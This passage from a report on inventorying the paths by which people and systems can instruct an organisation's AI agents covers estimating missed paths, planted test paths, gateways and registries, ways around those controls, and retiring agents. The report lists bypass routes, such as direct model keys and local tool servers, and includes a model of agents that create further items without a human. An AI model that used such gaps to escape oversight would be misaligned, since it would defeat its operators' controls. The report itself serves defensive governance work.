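The calculation assumes that a path found in the settings is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the logs. In practice, some paths are easy for every method to find. A system might have 300 paths, of which 100 are easy to find and 200 are hard. If each search found 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each would list 110 paths, with 83 in common. The estimate would be about 146, less than half the true number. The 95% interval would run only from 138 to 153, because it allows for chance but not for a wrong assumption.

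In 1998, researchers used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web. A later analysis, which allowed some pages to be easier to find than others, produced a figure about 2.5 times as large, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026).

Searches that focus on different places cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. A scan of laptops and a cloud platform's list of agents will have few entries in common, however thorough both are. If each found 100 agents and they shared two, the simple formula would give a total of 5,000. An operator should therefore compare only searches that cover the same places, make a separate estimate for each kind of path, and add the results.

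Rapid turnover also makes the estimate too high. Suppose the hospital runs the log search two months after the settings search and has meanwhile closed a fifth of its paths and opened as many new ones. The overlap would fall from 60 to about 48, and the estimate would rise from 180 to 225, even though the number of paths had not changed. It is best to run both searches in the same week.

An operator that already runs regular scans can correct for paths being added and removed between them. Paris and colleagues compared 15 crawls of German university websites and found that the longer the time between two crawls, the fewer pages they had in common. They extended this trend back to a gap of zero to estimate how much two simultaneous crawls would overlap, and concluded that each crawl covered about 46% of the pages it could have reached. About 27% of the pages turned over each year. This method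 would probably overestimate coverage for a company's scanner, because a scanner that returns to the same easy paths every month produces scans that overlap heavily no matter how far apart they are.

Clerical errors also affect the estimate. If the two lists give ten shared paths different names, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. Entries that turn out not to be paths also inflate the total, so someone should confirm that each find is a path before counting it.

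The worst problem is paths that neither search can find. If the hospital had another 200 paths running through its suppliers' computers, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 180. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that any estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen items relate to the seen ones, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Models that fit the same lists equally well can give totals that differ by any amount.

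### Adding a third search or a random sample

A third list can at least reveal whether the other two depend on each other. Suppose the hospital also searches its code and finds 75 paths:

| Found by the code search? | Both other searches | Settings only | Logs only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| No | 30 | 40 | 20 | Unknown |

If the settings and log searches were independent, they should both have missed about 20 × 10/30 ≈ 7 of the paths the code search found. They actually missed 15, which is 2.25 times as many. Under independence, about 40 × 20/30 ≈ 27 paths would have been missed by all three searches, and multiplying by 2.25 raises that to 60. The hospital has now found 165 paths, but its estimate of the total has risen from 180 to 225. This method still assumes that the factor of 2.25 also applies to paths the code search missed, which nobody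 can check.

Random sampling is a more reliable way to make searches independent. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had relapsed. They combined hospital reports, which could be unrepresentative in any way, with a check of the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random. Appearing in the hospital reports therefore could not affect a patient's chance of being in the sample.

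The hospital could list its 400 shared folders, mailboxes and database tables, draw 40 at random, and have someone check by hand whether an agent reads each one. If three of the 40 feed an agent and are missing from the inventory, then about 3/0.1 = 30 of the 400 are probably missing. The standard error is about 16, so a larger sample would be worth the work. The estimate covers only the 400 places on the list and assumes that the person checking doesn't miss anything.

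### Experience in software and networks

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). A project manager can use the estimate to decide whether to order another inspection. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates were substantially too low, which is discouraging for anyone with only two searches. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found underestimation and proposed correcting for it with a factor based on experience. Operators don't yet have the past results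 needed to calculate such a factor for instruction paths.

The most relevant large study, *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* (Zander, Andrew and colleagues, 2013), estimated how many of the internet's older-style addresses were in use. Sending a test message to every address revealed 524 million. Adding six other sources, including logs from a gaming platform and Wikipedia edits, brought the total to 714 million. From the overlaps between sources, the researchers estimated that at least 950 to 1,090 million were in use, so the test messages had found about half. They call this a probable underestimate, partly because private servers were "effectively invisible" to every source. Tool servers on laptops are similarly invisible to an outside scan.

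Two automated searches of the same text are particularly likely to miss the same items. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a keyword search flagged 49 items in a sample of 2,000 and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. The paper treats this estimate as a warning about what the searches miss, not as a count. An operator that searches its code in two similar ways should treat its own estimate the same way.

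### Applying the method to the Padilla scan

Padilla's scan of public tool servers used eleven sources and could have been a good test of the method. But the paper doesn't give the number of servers each pair of sources shared, so nobody can calculate an estimate from the sources.

The third run confirmed 464 servers and the fourth confirmed 296, of which 271 were also in the third. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 507, with a narrow interval of 495 to 518. This can't be the number of public tool servers, since Censys had counted over 21,000 endpoints two months earlier. Censys used a broader definition that includes servers on unusual ports, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

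Both runs used the same eleven sources, so they were not independent, and a server missing from all eleven could not appear in either run. High turnover between the runs would have raised the estimate, but evidently not nearly enough to compensate. At best, 507 is the number of servers that this scanner could find and confirm during those few days.

A table of overlaps between sources would allow a better, though still imperfect, estimate. Developers who publish a server's code on GitHub may also list the server in a directory, so those two sources probably share more servers than independent sources would. A certificate search works quite differently and would make a better comparison.

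### Planting test paths

An operator can also test a search on paths it has created. Someone outside the search team sets up harmless paths, keeps a sealed list of them, and compares the list with what the team finds. This person might share a folder with a guest account, connect a test app to a mailbox, or leave an old key with access to an AI service. Every planted path should lead to a test agent that can only return a fixed sentence, since otherwise the operator would be creating real security holes. Whoever planted the paths needs to remove them all afterwards.

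If the hospital plants 30 paths and the team finds them all, the search could still be missing about one such path in ten. A search that misses a share *q* of such paths would find all 30 with probability (1 − *q*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 9.5%. In general, after *n* successes and no failures, the miss rate could be as high as roughly 3/*n*, so the hospital would have to plant 300 paths to get the limit down to 1%. If the team missed three of the 30, the true miss rate could be as high as about 24%.

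These limits apply only to paths like the planted ones, which are often easier to find than real paths because the person planting them tends to think of the same hiding places as the people searching. Planted paths are also new and probably have sensible names and working settings, whereas a real path may have existed for eight years, pass through two companies, and depend on a workflow that nobody remembers. People also can't plant a kind of path that no one has thought of, such as the ServiceNow workflow that could start undeployed agents.

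Software researchers faced the same difficulty. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) noted that earlier studies had used documents with a known number of defects. They argued that capture-recapture methods needed testing on naturally occurring defects before anyone relied on them in real projects.

A detector's score can depend largely on the choice of test cases. In most runs, Canale and Soulis's detector found 80% of the planted agents, or 100% if the three harder cases are excluded.

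An operator can make planted paths more realistic by copying real ones. When someone finds an undocumented path by accident, the hospital can close it and plant a harmless replica in the next test. It should report results separately for each kind of path, because an inventory that finds every planted shared folder may still miss connected apps.

### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers, whether people or AI agents, search for real paths, and when they succeed there is little doubt that a path exists. After CodeWall's test of Lilli and Cathedral's test of Anthropic, the companies disputed the details but not that outsiders had found a way in. Outsiders may also try places that the operator left out of its own search, which no comparison of internal lists can cover.

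A failed test is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that particular testers didn't get in with the time, skills and permissions they had. Even a successful test doesn't measure coverage, because testers want to show what damage is possible and have little reason to look for other routes once one works.

The hospital can also use a test to estimate the inventory's coverage, by checking each path the testers used against the inventory as it stood beforehand. If the inventory had listed six of the eight paths they used, it covered about 75% of such paths. With so few paths, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%.

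With many testers, capture-recapture can be used again. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a system that treats samples of outside testers' reports as successive catches and predicts the total number of bugs. Some of the statistical models in the paper allow for some bugs being harder to find and some testers being better at finding them. An operator could apply this method with AI agents, which can easily repeat a test. But ten runs of one AI model are likely to try and miss similar things, so they shouldn't count as ten independent testers. Using different models, tools and starting points would make the runs more independent.

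### What an operator should report

Even fields with long experience of this problem often don't estimate how much they miss. Webster and Kemp were surprised that reviews of medical research routinely describe the search but not how many papers it probably missed. Public health agencies offer a better model. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* divides the number of reported cases by the estimated total and gives an interval for the result.

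The hospital could do the same once it has added all 150 paths to its inventory. Its estimated coverage is 150/180, or 83%. Dividing 150 by each end of the interval for the total gives a range of 76% to 93%. A full report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Date and boundary | 30 November to 4 December 2026; paths inside the hospital, traced back to people |
| Paths found | 150 |
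| Estimated total | 180 (95% interval 161 to 198) |
| Coverage | 83% (76% to 93%); probably too high, because both searches favour busy, well-documented paths |
| Methods | Access settings and agents' logs, searched in the same week |
| Planted paths | 30 of 30 shared folders found; up to 10% of similar paths could still be missing |
| Outside test | Two testers for ten days; used four paths, one of them not in the inventory |
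| Not searched | Personal devices, suppliers' internal systems, agents that keep no logs |

Experts disagree about whether to publish an estimate when its assumptions are doubtful. Webster and Kemp think a minimum estimate of what a search missed is better than none. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say researchers shouldn't produce an estimate if they can't justify the assumption behind it. For an inventory, it seems sensible to publish an estimate if the operator knows whether it is likely to be too high or too low. The hospital can then say that at least 30 paths are probably missing, which is enough to justify another search. If some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, as turnover and shared sources did in the Padilla scan, the operator should report only the number of paths found and explain why it has no estimate.

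Readers should check the methods and the places not searched before they look at the percentage. Two copies of the same scanner would produce identical lists, so the formula would give 100% coverage even if both missed the same paths.

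## Keeping the inventory current and closing unused paths

An inventory starts going out of date as soon as the search ends. The hospital had listed 150 of an estimated 180 paths. If a fifth of the paths close over the next two months and as many new ones open, about 120 of the listed paths will still work, and the inventory's coverage will fall from 83% to 67%.

The hospital can search repeatedly for new paths, or it can set up its systems to block any path that isn't on the list. Searches need nobody's cooperation and can find paths of any kind, but each new path works unrecorded until the next search. Blocking unlisted paths gives anyone who wants a new one a reason to register it first, but it works much better for programs than for text. A gateway can refuse an unregistered tool server, but it can't detect that a listed folder has gained 50 new editors, so the hospital will always need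 some searches.

### Making an unlisted path fail

Suppose the hospital's pharmacist wants to run the stock-checking script with approval. Under a strict system, it would work like this:

1. The pharmacist enters the agent in the register, with its purpose, owner, expiry date and the tool servers it needs.
2. The identity system gives the agent its own identity, so it doesn't share the pharmacist's login or a general service account.
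3. The agent requests a credential. The system issues one only if the register has a current entry for the agent, and the credential lasts an hour.
4. The agent sends all its model and tool calls through a gateway, which checks the credential and refuses any tool server that isn't on the agent's allow-list.
5. When the entry expires or somebody removes it, the system issues no more credentials, and the agent stops working within the hour.

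Leaving out one part can make the others ineffective. If the script has its own key for a model provider, it can bypass the gateway, so the hospital must keep these keys at the gateway and block direct connections. If two agents share an identity, the gateway can't give them different allow-lists. If credentials never expire, an agent can keep working after somebody removes its entry. Even a complete system guarantees only that an entry exists, and the pharmacist may have described the agent incorrectly.

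Google sells a gateway of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, it blocks agents' calls to any tool server, tool or other agent missing from the customer's registry, unless an administrator changes this default. Administrators can also allow or deny calls based on the tool's name or whether it can write as well as read. Google advises customers to start with a dry run, in which the gateway blocks no requests, and to write the rules after seeing what the agents do.

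The gateway is better at controlling what agents can reach than who can instruct them. It does not enforce Google's standard access permissions on incoming requests, so the operator needs another way to decide who may use an agent. It also covers only agents on two Google platforms, and on one of them, Gemini Enterprise, it handles only outgoing calls.

### What the MCP rules require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules in force since 28 July. Authorisation remains optional, but a remote server that follows the rules must check that each token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token. A token stolen from a parcel-tracking server therefore shouldn't give access to a payroll server.

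A client, the part of the host that talks to a server, also needs an ID from the server's login service. It can get one in three ways:

- **Pre-registration:** somebody arranges the ID beforehand.
- **Metadata document:** the ID is a web address where the client publishes a description of itself, which the login service fetches and checks.
- **Dynamic registration:** the client registers itself on the spot.

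The July revision deprecated dynamic registration, although it still works with older systems. Pre-registration best suits an operator that wants a record before a connection exists, because someone has to register the client first. The revision also ties a client's credentials to the login service that issued them, so a client must register again if the server moves to a different login service (Model Context Protocol (2026)). An operator can treat the new registration as a reason to review the server.

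An extension to the protocol can put the allow-list in the company's identity provider, the system that already handles employees' logins. The employee logs in once, and the client requests permission from the identity provider to use a particular server. If the company's policy forbids that server, the client doesn't get a token for it. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that the extension was stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic's Claude products and servers from companies such as Atlassian and Figma support it too.

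An administrator can revoke an employee's access to all these servers from one place. Model Context Protocol describes revocation as immediate, although a token that a server's login service has already issued could presumably still work until it expires. The extension is off by default, and it has no effect on a server that accepts a fixed key or requires no credential.

Tool servers on an employee's own machine are a larger gap. The authorisation rules do not apply to local servers that communicate with the host directly instead of over the web. These servers take their credentials from settings on the machine and usually run with all the rights of the agent that started them.

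*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy modelled on Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. Each tool server gets a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, and a program outside the server enforces the list. The team generated lists automatically and sent 96 to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. The program added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds and stopped most of the attacks in tests with malicious servers.

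It cannot stop a server from misusing access that its list allows, and the server's maintainer still belongs in the inventory as an instructor.

### What registries and identity products do

Companies use the word "registry" for both catalogues and controls. AWS released its Agent Registry in August (AWS, 2026). The registry automatically detects agents that run on Amazon's AgentCore service, and people add other records by hand or from a web address. Colleagues can find a record only after an administrator approves it, according to InfoQ (2026). The registry helps people reuse approved tools, but an agent without a record can still run.

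Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May, but this count doesn't measure how many agents are missing. The product can import agents from other companies' platforms. Microsoft is giving these agents identities in Entra, its identity system, and expected to finish in December. It has also replaced the stored keys that connect supported platforms to Agent 365 with a method that needs no long-lived secret.

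Agents in Entra come from a "blueprint", a template that can produce many agent identities. Microsoft recommends setting permissions and policies on the blueprint so that all its agents inherit them. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) warns that an intruder who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent identity made from it, even in other organisations. The inventory therefore needs to list everyone who can edit each blueprint, including a supplier's staff.

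| System | What enters the list automatically | What happens to an unlisted agent or tool | Ways around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Agent Registry | Agents and gateways on AgentCore | Colleagues can't find it, but it can run | Any other platform |
| Microsoft Agent 365 and Entra | Microsoft's agents and those on connected platforms | Policies for agent identities may not reach it | Ordinary application accounts; agents with only a model provider's key |
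| Google's Agent Gateway | Agents on Agent Runtime, and Google's own tool servers | The gateway blocks calls to it by default | Agents outside Google's platforms; a changed default |
| MCP's enterprise extension | Nothing; administrators approve each server | The client gets no token for it | Local servers; servers without the extension |

Some of these gaps come from older agents. Earlier versions of Microsoft's tools created agents as ordinary applications without an agent identity, and those agents may still be running. Microsoft also notes that some existing blueprints may not appear in Agent 365 until somebody registers them. An operator that relies on a registry should therefore compare it at least once with the list of all applications.

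Agents can also be hard to identify in logs. Entra records an agent's actions among those of applications or users, and Microsoft says administrators have to look up the identity behind an entry to tell whether it came from an agent.

### How quickly unapproved agents could multiply

Canale and Soulis offer a simple model of how fast an operator would have to retire unapproved tools to keep up. It counts the scripts, automations and tool servers that agents and their users leave behind:

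*next month's stock* = (1 − *d* + *s*) × *this month's stock* + *new creations*

Here *d* is the share of items that disappear each month, and *s* is the rate at which existing items create more without a human. Only agents can do this, so *s* is the share of items that are agents multiplied by the number of items each agent creates per month. New creations come from employees. In Canale and Soulis's example, each employee makes half an item a month with an agent's help.

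With *s* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05, the stock grows by 5% a month even if employees create nothing new, so 1,000 items become about 1,800 in a year. With *d* = 0.15, the stock shrinks by 5% a month before counting the items employees create. It levels off when that loss equals the half item each employee creates per month, at 0.5/0.05 = 10 items per employee. This is still ten times the example's level for unapproved software without agents.

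The values are illustrative, and as far as Canale and Soulis know, nobody has measured *s*. The result is very sensitive to *s*. If it were 0.14 instead of 0.10, the stock would settle at 50 items per employee, and at 0.15 it would never settle. The example also assumes that every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent. The model can't forecast how many agents a company will have, partly because it leaves out limits such as people's attention and computing budgets.

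It is more useful for comparing remedies. Offering good approved tools could halve new creations, which would cut the final stock from 10 to 5. Raising *d* from 0.15 to 0.25 would reduce the final stock to about 3.3.

In the model, an abandoned item is gone, but in practice an abandoned script with a working key is still an access path. Putting an expiry date on credentials solves this. Retiring 15% of items a month gives them an average life of just under seven months, so making credentials expire after six months unless renewed would close abandoned paths at about that rate.

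### Retiring a path

For a path that seems to be unused, the safest order is to start with steps that are easy to undo:

1. Find the owner and ask what depends on the path. If it has no owner, ask the people who receive the agent's output.
2. Watch the logs for at least one full cycle of the work.
3. Disable the path without deleting anything.
4. Wait for another full cycle, and tell the help desk what to look out for.
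5. Revoke every credential and permission that served the path, on each system that issued one.
6. Delete the agent or connection.
7. Test that the path is dead by trying to use it from where it used to work.

The waiting periods matter because some important jobs run rarely. An agent that compiles a quarterly report has about a two-in-three chance of not running in any given 30 days, so a month without log entries is weak evidence that nobody needs the agent.

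Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends first trying a blocking policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked. Disabling an identity stops it from getting new tokens but keeps its settings, so an administrator can quickly switch it back on.

Deletion is harder to undo. Microsoft keeps deleted agents for 30 days, so if an agent that produces a quarterly report is deleted, that period may end before anyone notices the report is missing. Deleting a blueprint also deletes all the agents made from it, but their deletion can start hours or days later. If an administrator restores the blueprint before then, nothing is lost. After that, each agent must be restored separately, so a blueprint with 200 agents would require 200 restorations.

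Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the clean-up also deletes the user accounts that some agents have. One page includes these accounts in the clean-up, while another tells administrators to manually delete any leftover accounts, which can no longer log in. The hospital should check for leftover accounts before it marks an agent as retired.

People tend to skip the fifth step because the agent has already stopped. But disabling its identity in Entra doesn't cancel a key for a model provider or a password for a database, and anyone with a copy of either can still use it. If the path runs through a document or mailbox, the hospital has to remove the agent's access to that source, then confirm the result with a test sentence.

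If strangers can use a path, or someone may have stolen its credentials, the hospital should immediately disable the path and revoke the credentials, then deal with any disruption.

The inventory should keep the entry for a closed path, marked as retired, with the date and the result of the test. Old paths can return, as Grok's deprecated instructions did, and people searching for paths can recognise them only if there is still a record.

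### Orphaned agents and emergency access

An agent is orphaned when nobody is accountable for it any more. Entra requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor, who is accountable for the agent, while technical owners are optional (Microsoft). When a sponsor leaves or changes roles, Microsoft's workflows can automatically transfer the sponsorship to someone else. The agent still has a sponsor, but the new one may know nothing about it. The hospital could give new sponsors 30 days to confirm what an agent does and disable the agent if they don't reply.

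*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from Entra Diff, an unofficial tracker of Microsoft's documentation, reports that sponsors can disable or delete an agent but can't re-enable or restore it. This is reasonable because stopping an agent is usually the urgent part, but an owner or administrator must be available to reverse the mistake when a sponsor stops the wrong one.

To stop many agents at once, an administrator in Entra can disable a blueprint, which blocks all its agents, or apply a temporary hold to every agent identity in the organisation. The hold needs three policies, which cover agents' own identities, agents' user accounts, and people who sign in to agents. The hospital should set these up in report-only mode before an incident, to find out what they would break. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities can make some of its own security agents fail, and investigators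 may need those agents. The hold doesn't affect agents that run as ordinary applications.

A supplier can cause the same disruption. Entra Diff notes that disabling a shared blueprint everywhere can make related agents in other organisations fail, so the hospital could lose an agent without changing anything itself.

Central controls create another risk. If the gateway or identity provider fails, every agent behind the gateway may stop. The hospital needs a way to discharge patients without the agent, and probably a "break-glass" account, which is an administrator's account reserved for emergencies. This account must not depend on the system that has failed, so it has to bypass some of the controls.

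The inventory entry for the emergency account should name who can use it, and any use should raise an alarm. Staff should replace its password after each use and test the account twice a year. If they open a direct route around the gateway during a failure, that route should close automatically after a few hours, because they may forget it once the gateway works again.

### Events that call for a fresh review

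A review every quarter is useful as a fallback, but many changes shouldn't wait that long.

| Event | What may have changed | What to review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A product gains an AI feature | What old interfaces and keys can reach | Repeat the tests of old keys and interfaces |
| A supplier changes its product, staff access or own suppliers | Who can act through the connection | The supplier's entry and its answers to earlier questions |
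| A tool server changes its tools or descriptions | What the agent can do and what it reads | The full text that the model receives |
| The model or its safeguards change | How the agent responds to injected instructions | Repeat the injection tests |
| An employee leaves or changes jobs | Who answers for agents and connections | Everything the person owned, sponsored or connected |
| Two organisations merge | Membership of groups and links between directories | A new count for every group with access |
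| A project or contract ends | Whether anyone still needs the path | Start the retirement procedure |
| Staff restore a system from a backup | Retired paths may work again | Compare the restored system with retired entries |

When an employee leaves, closing their account ends their own access, but an agent they built may have its own identity and keep running for years.

A merger can give more people a way to influence an agent without anyone changing the agent itself. If the hospital takes over a clinic and adds its 300 staff to the group "all clinical staff", they can edit everything that group can, including any folder that an agent reads. The inventory would still list the same group, so the review has to check whether the number of members has changed.

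A supplier's change can require customers to act, as Microsoft's change of agent registry did in 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* announced that the old registration interface would close on 15 June, and that agents registered only through it would stop working unless customers registered them again. Customers who saw the notice had a good opportunity to check whether they still needed each agent before registering it again.

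None of these reviews will happen unless the person who keeps the inventory hears about the event. The personnel and purchasing departments often know first, so the hospital could have their systems notify that person automatically when an employee leaves or a contract ends.

### Whether strict registration drives agents out of sight

People can avoid strict controls by moving to systems that the controls don't cover. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities might push teams to build agents with ordinary application accounts, which would make the agents harder to distinguish from other software. The maintainers of MCP think that making each employee authorise each server pushes people toward "brittle workarounds". Canale and Soulis cite a model of companies where employees bring their own AI tools. In that model, banning those tools left nearly as much risk as baseline measures did.

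The objection is plausible, but these sources are weak evidence for it. None of them measured what employees did after a company made registration compulsory. Prohibition also differs from registration, which lets people use an agent once they have listed it.

How strict the rules should be depends largely on what an agent needs from the organisation. The pharmacist's agent is useless without stock data, so the pharmacist has a good reason to register it if that is the only way to get a credential. An agent that rewrites text an employee pastes into it needs nothing from the hospital, so strict rules would give the hospital little control over it and give the employee a reason to hide it. It makes sense to be strict about credentials for the hospital's own systems, and to ask for little more than a name and a purpose for agents that don't use them.

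The hospital can also separate registration from approval by accepting every new entry immediately, giving the agent an identity with almost no permissions, and requiring approval for any further permissions. Entra's setting that lets any user create a blueprint could support this. The register would fill with experiments, but expiry dates would remove most of them.

Registration should also bring some benefit. With MCP's enterprise extension, approved servers connect as soon as an employee logs in, while employees have to set up unapproved ones by hand.

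The hospital can check whether the objection applies to it by searching laptops and bills and counting the unregistered agents before it introduces the rules, then repeating the same searches six months later. If registrations rise but the searches also find more unregistered agents, the approved route may be too slow, or the rules may cover agents that the hospital should leave alone.

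## What regulators require high-stakes operators to record

The hospital could choose how strict to be about registration. Banks, government agencies and power companies have less choice because they are already subject to laws or official guidance on keeping lists of systems, suppliers or uses of AI. None of the regimes below requires a list of everyone who can instruct a model, though some require parts of such a list.

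| Regime | Who keeps the record | What it contains | Updates | Who checks it | Does it list instructors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Automatic logs, and an entry in an EU database | Logs run continuously | National authorities, sometimes the EU's AI Office | No |
| DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance | Financial firms | Contracts with technology suppliers | As contracts change, with a report at least once a year | National regulators, then three European authorities | Only supplier companies |
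| US federal AI inventories | Federal agencies | Uses of AI | At least once a year | The White House budget office; congressional auditors | No |
| Guidance on industrial control systems | Owners and operators | Equipment, connections and AI components | Whenever something changes | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Partly, through outside connections |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

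The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which National Law Review says are used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank therefore has a group of people who are supposed to control the system, but many more people may be able to control it.

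The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must record the input that led to each match and who verified it. A credit system's logs could therefore meet the Act's general logging requirement without showing who wrote each document the model read.

Article 49 requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database before release, and public authorities to register their use of them. The entries describe the system and its purpose. Providers must also register systems that are used in a listed area but that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The 2026 amendment shortened the entry for these systems, but the provider must still document its assessment and show it to national authorities on request.

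That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't include the registration article, but it covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so registration probably has little effect before those dates.

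Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an agent from 2027 for years without these duties. This is unfortunate for record-keeping because old systems have had the most time to accumulate forgotten access paths.

### Technology suppliers under DORA

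The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, covering both the firm and its group, according to Finadium's *ESAs report 6.5% data quality pass rate after DORA dry run*. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* explains that national regulators pass the registers to the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities, which use them partly to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial system. For services that support critical or important functions, the register also covers subcontractors.

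The authorities held a voluntary trial of the registers in 2024. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* reports that 1,039 firms took part and that the authorities could analyse 947 registers. Only 6.5% passed every data quality check, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. Missing mandatory information caused 86% of the errors.

The pass rate makes the registers look worse than they were. Vixio's *EU Authorities Signal DORA Reporting Progress On Track* reports about 235,000 failures in more than nine million data points, or 2.5%. If a register had just 100 data points, each with an independent 2.5% chance of failing, it would pass every check only about 8% of the time. The trial also accepted partial registers, which official reporting does not accept.

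These checks detect an empty field in a supplier's entry, but a firm that forgot to list the supplier altogether could still pass. The trial therefore provides a lot of evidence about how well firms fill in the form, but very little about whether they list every supplier.

### Audits of US federal inventories

The Advancing American AI Act requires federal agencies to keep an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI and publish it every year. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses, some research and some common commercial products. The exemption for commercial products could leave instruction paths out of the published inventory, since an ordinary AI office assistant may read mail from strangers.

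In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the inventory of AI uses kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 65 of the 126 were exempt from public reporting. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries, almost half. More than a quarter didn't state the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked the project's status or stage.

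Many entries were also late. Forty-three projects had begun before the first public inventory in August 2022 but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Work on a tool for identifying possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the tool took more than two and a half years to appear.

More worryingly, the inventory left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several contracted tools that gathered online information for criminal cases. Officials responsible for missing entries knew about the IRS's AI rules but didn't know they covered contracted tools, which wasn't explicit in the policy. Criminal investigators also worried about revealing their methods to colleagues outside law enforcement.

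Staff cuts made the faults harder to fix. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 and accepted partial entries, because officials preferred an entry with only a name and a contact to no entry at all. That seems right as a first step, since somebody can follow up on an incomplete entry, but it fails if nobody has time to do so.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. One entry covered a model for selecting tax returns to audit, which began as a research tool and then spread to two other units. The IRS considered the goal similar enough for a single entry. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks could differ. GAO's approach suits an inventory of access paths better, since each unit may bring its own staff, documents and connections.

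Other agencies have had problems similar to the IRS's. In an earlier audit of 20 agencies' inventories, GAO found comprehensive information in five and incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and its first inventory listed only seven uses. SBA officials told GAO they couldn't determine why the agency hadn't published inventories in those years, and cited missing documentation and staff turnover.

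GAO looked for missing IRS entries by reading documents and interviewing officials. It did not try to estimate how many uses were missing, so the omissions it found are a minimum.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as water treatment or power distribution. In August 2025, nine agencies led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity*. The guide lists 14 high-priority fields to record for each piece of equipment, including its user accounts and open network ports. It also recommends recording the roles of operators, technicians and vendors, but specifies that a role means responsibility for operation or maintenance, not access.

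British-led guidance comes closer to an inventory of instruction paths. NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* lists three priorities for deciding which systems to document first. One is outside connections that can change settings or directly control the process. Each connection needs an approved business case and periodic reviews. NCSC's *Secure connectivity for operational technology* also calls for a senior owner for the risk of each new connection, and for a check on whether the connection would make the system harder to isolate in an incident.

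In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which tells operators to inventory AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log their inputs and outputs. The guidance covers what the AI itself relies on less thoroughly. A water company could list every pump that responds to a model's forecasts and still omit the contractor who edits the maintenance notes the model reads. The guidance also recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features in their products and let the operator switch certain features off.

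Its advice on logs includes giving each AI system an identity distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. How to do this for agents is not yet settled. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper of open questions, including which details an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last for one task or permanently, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The questions also cover audit records and prompt injection (NIST, 2026).

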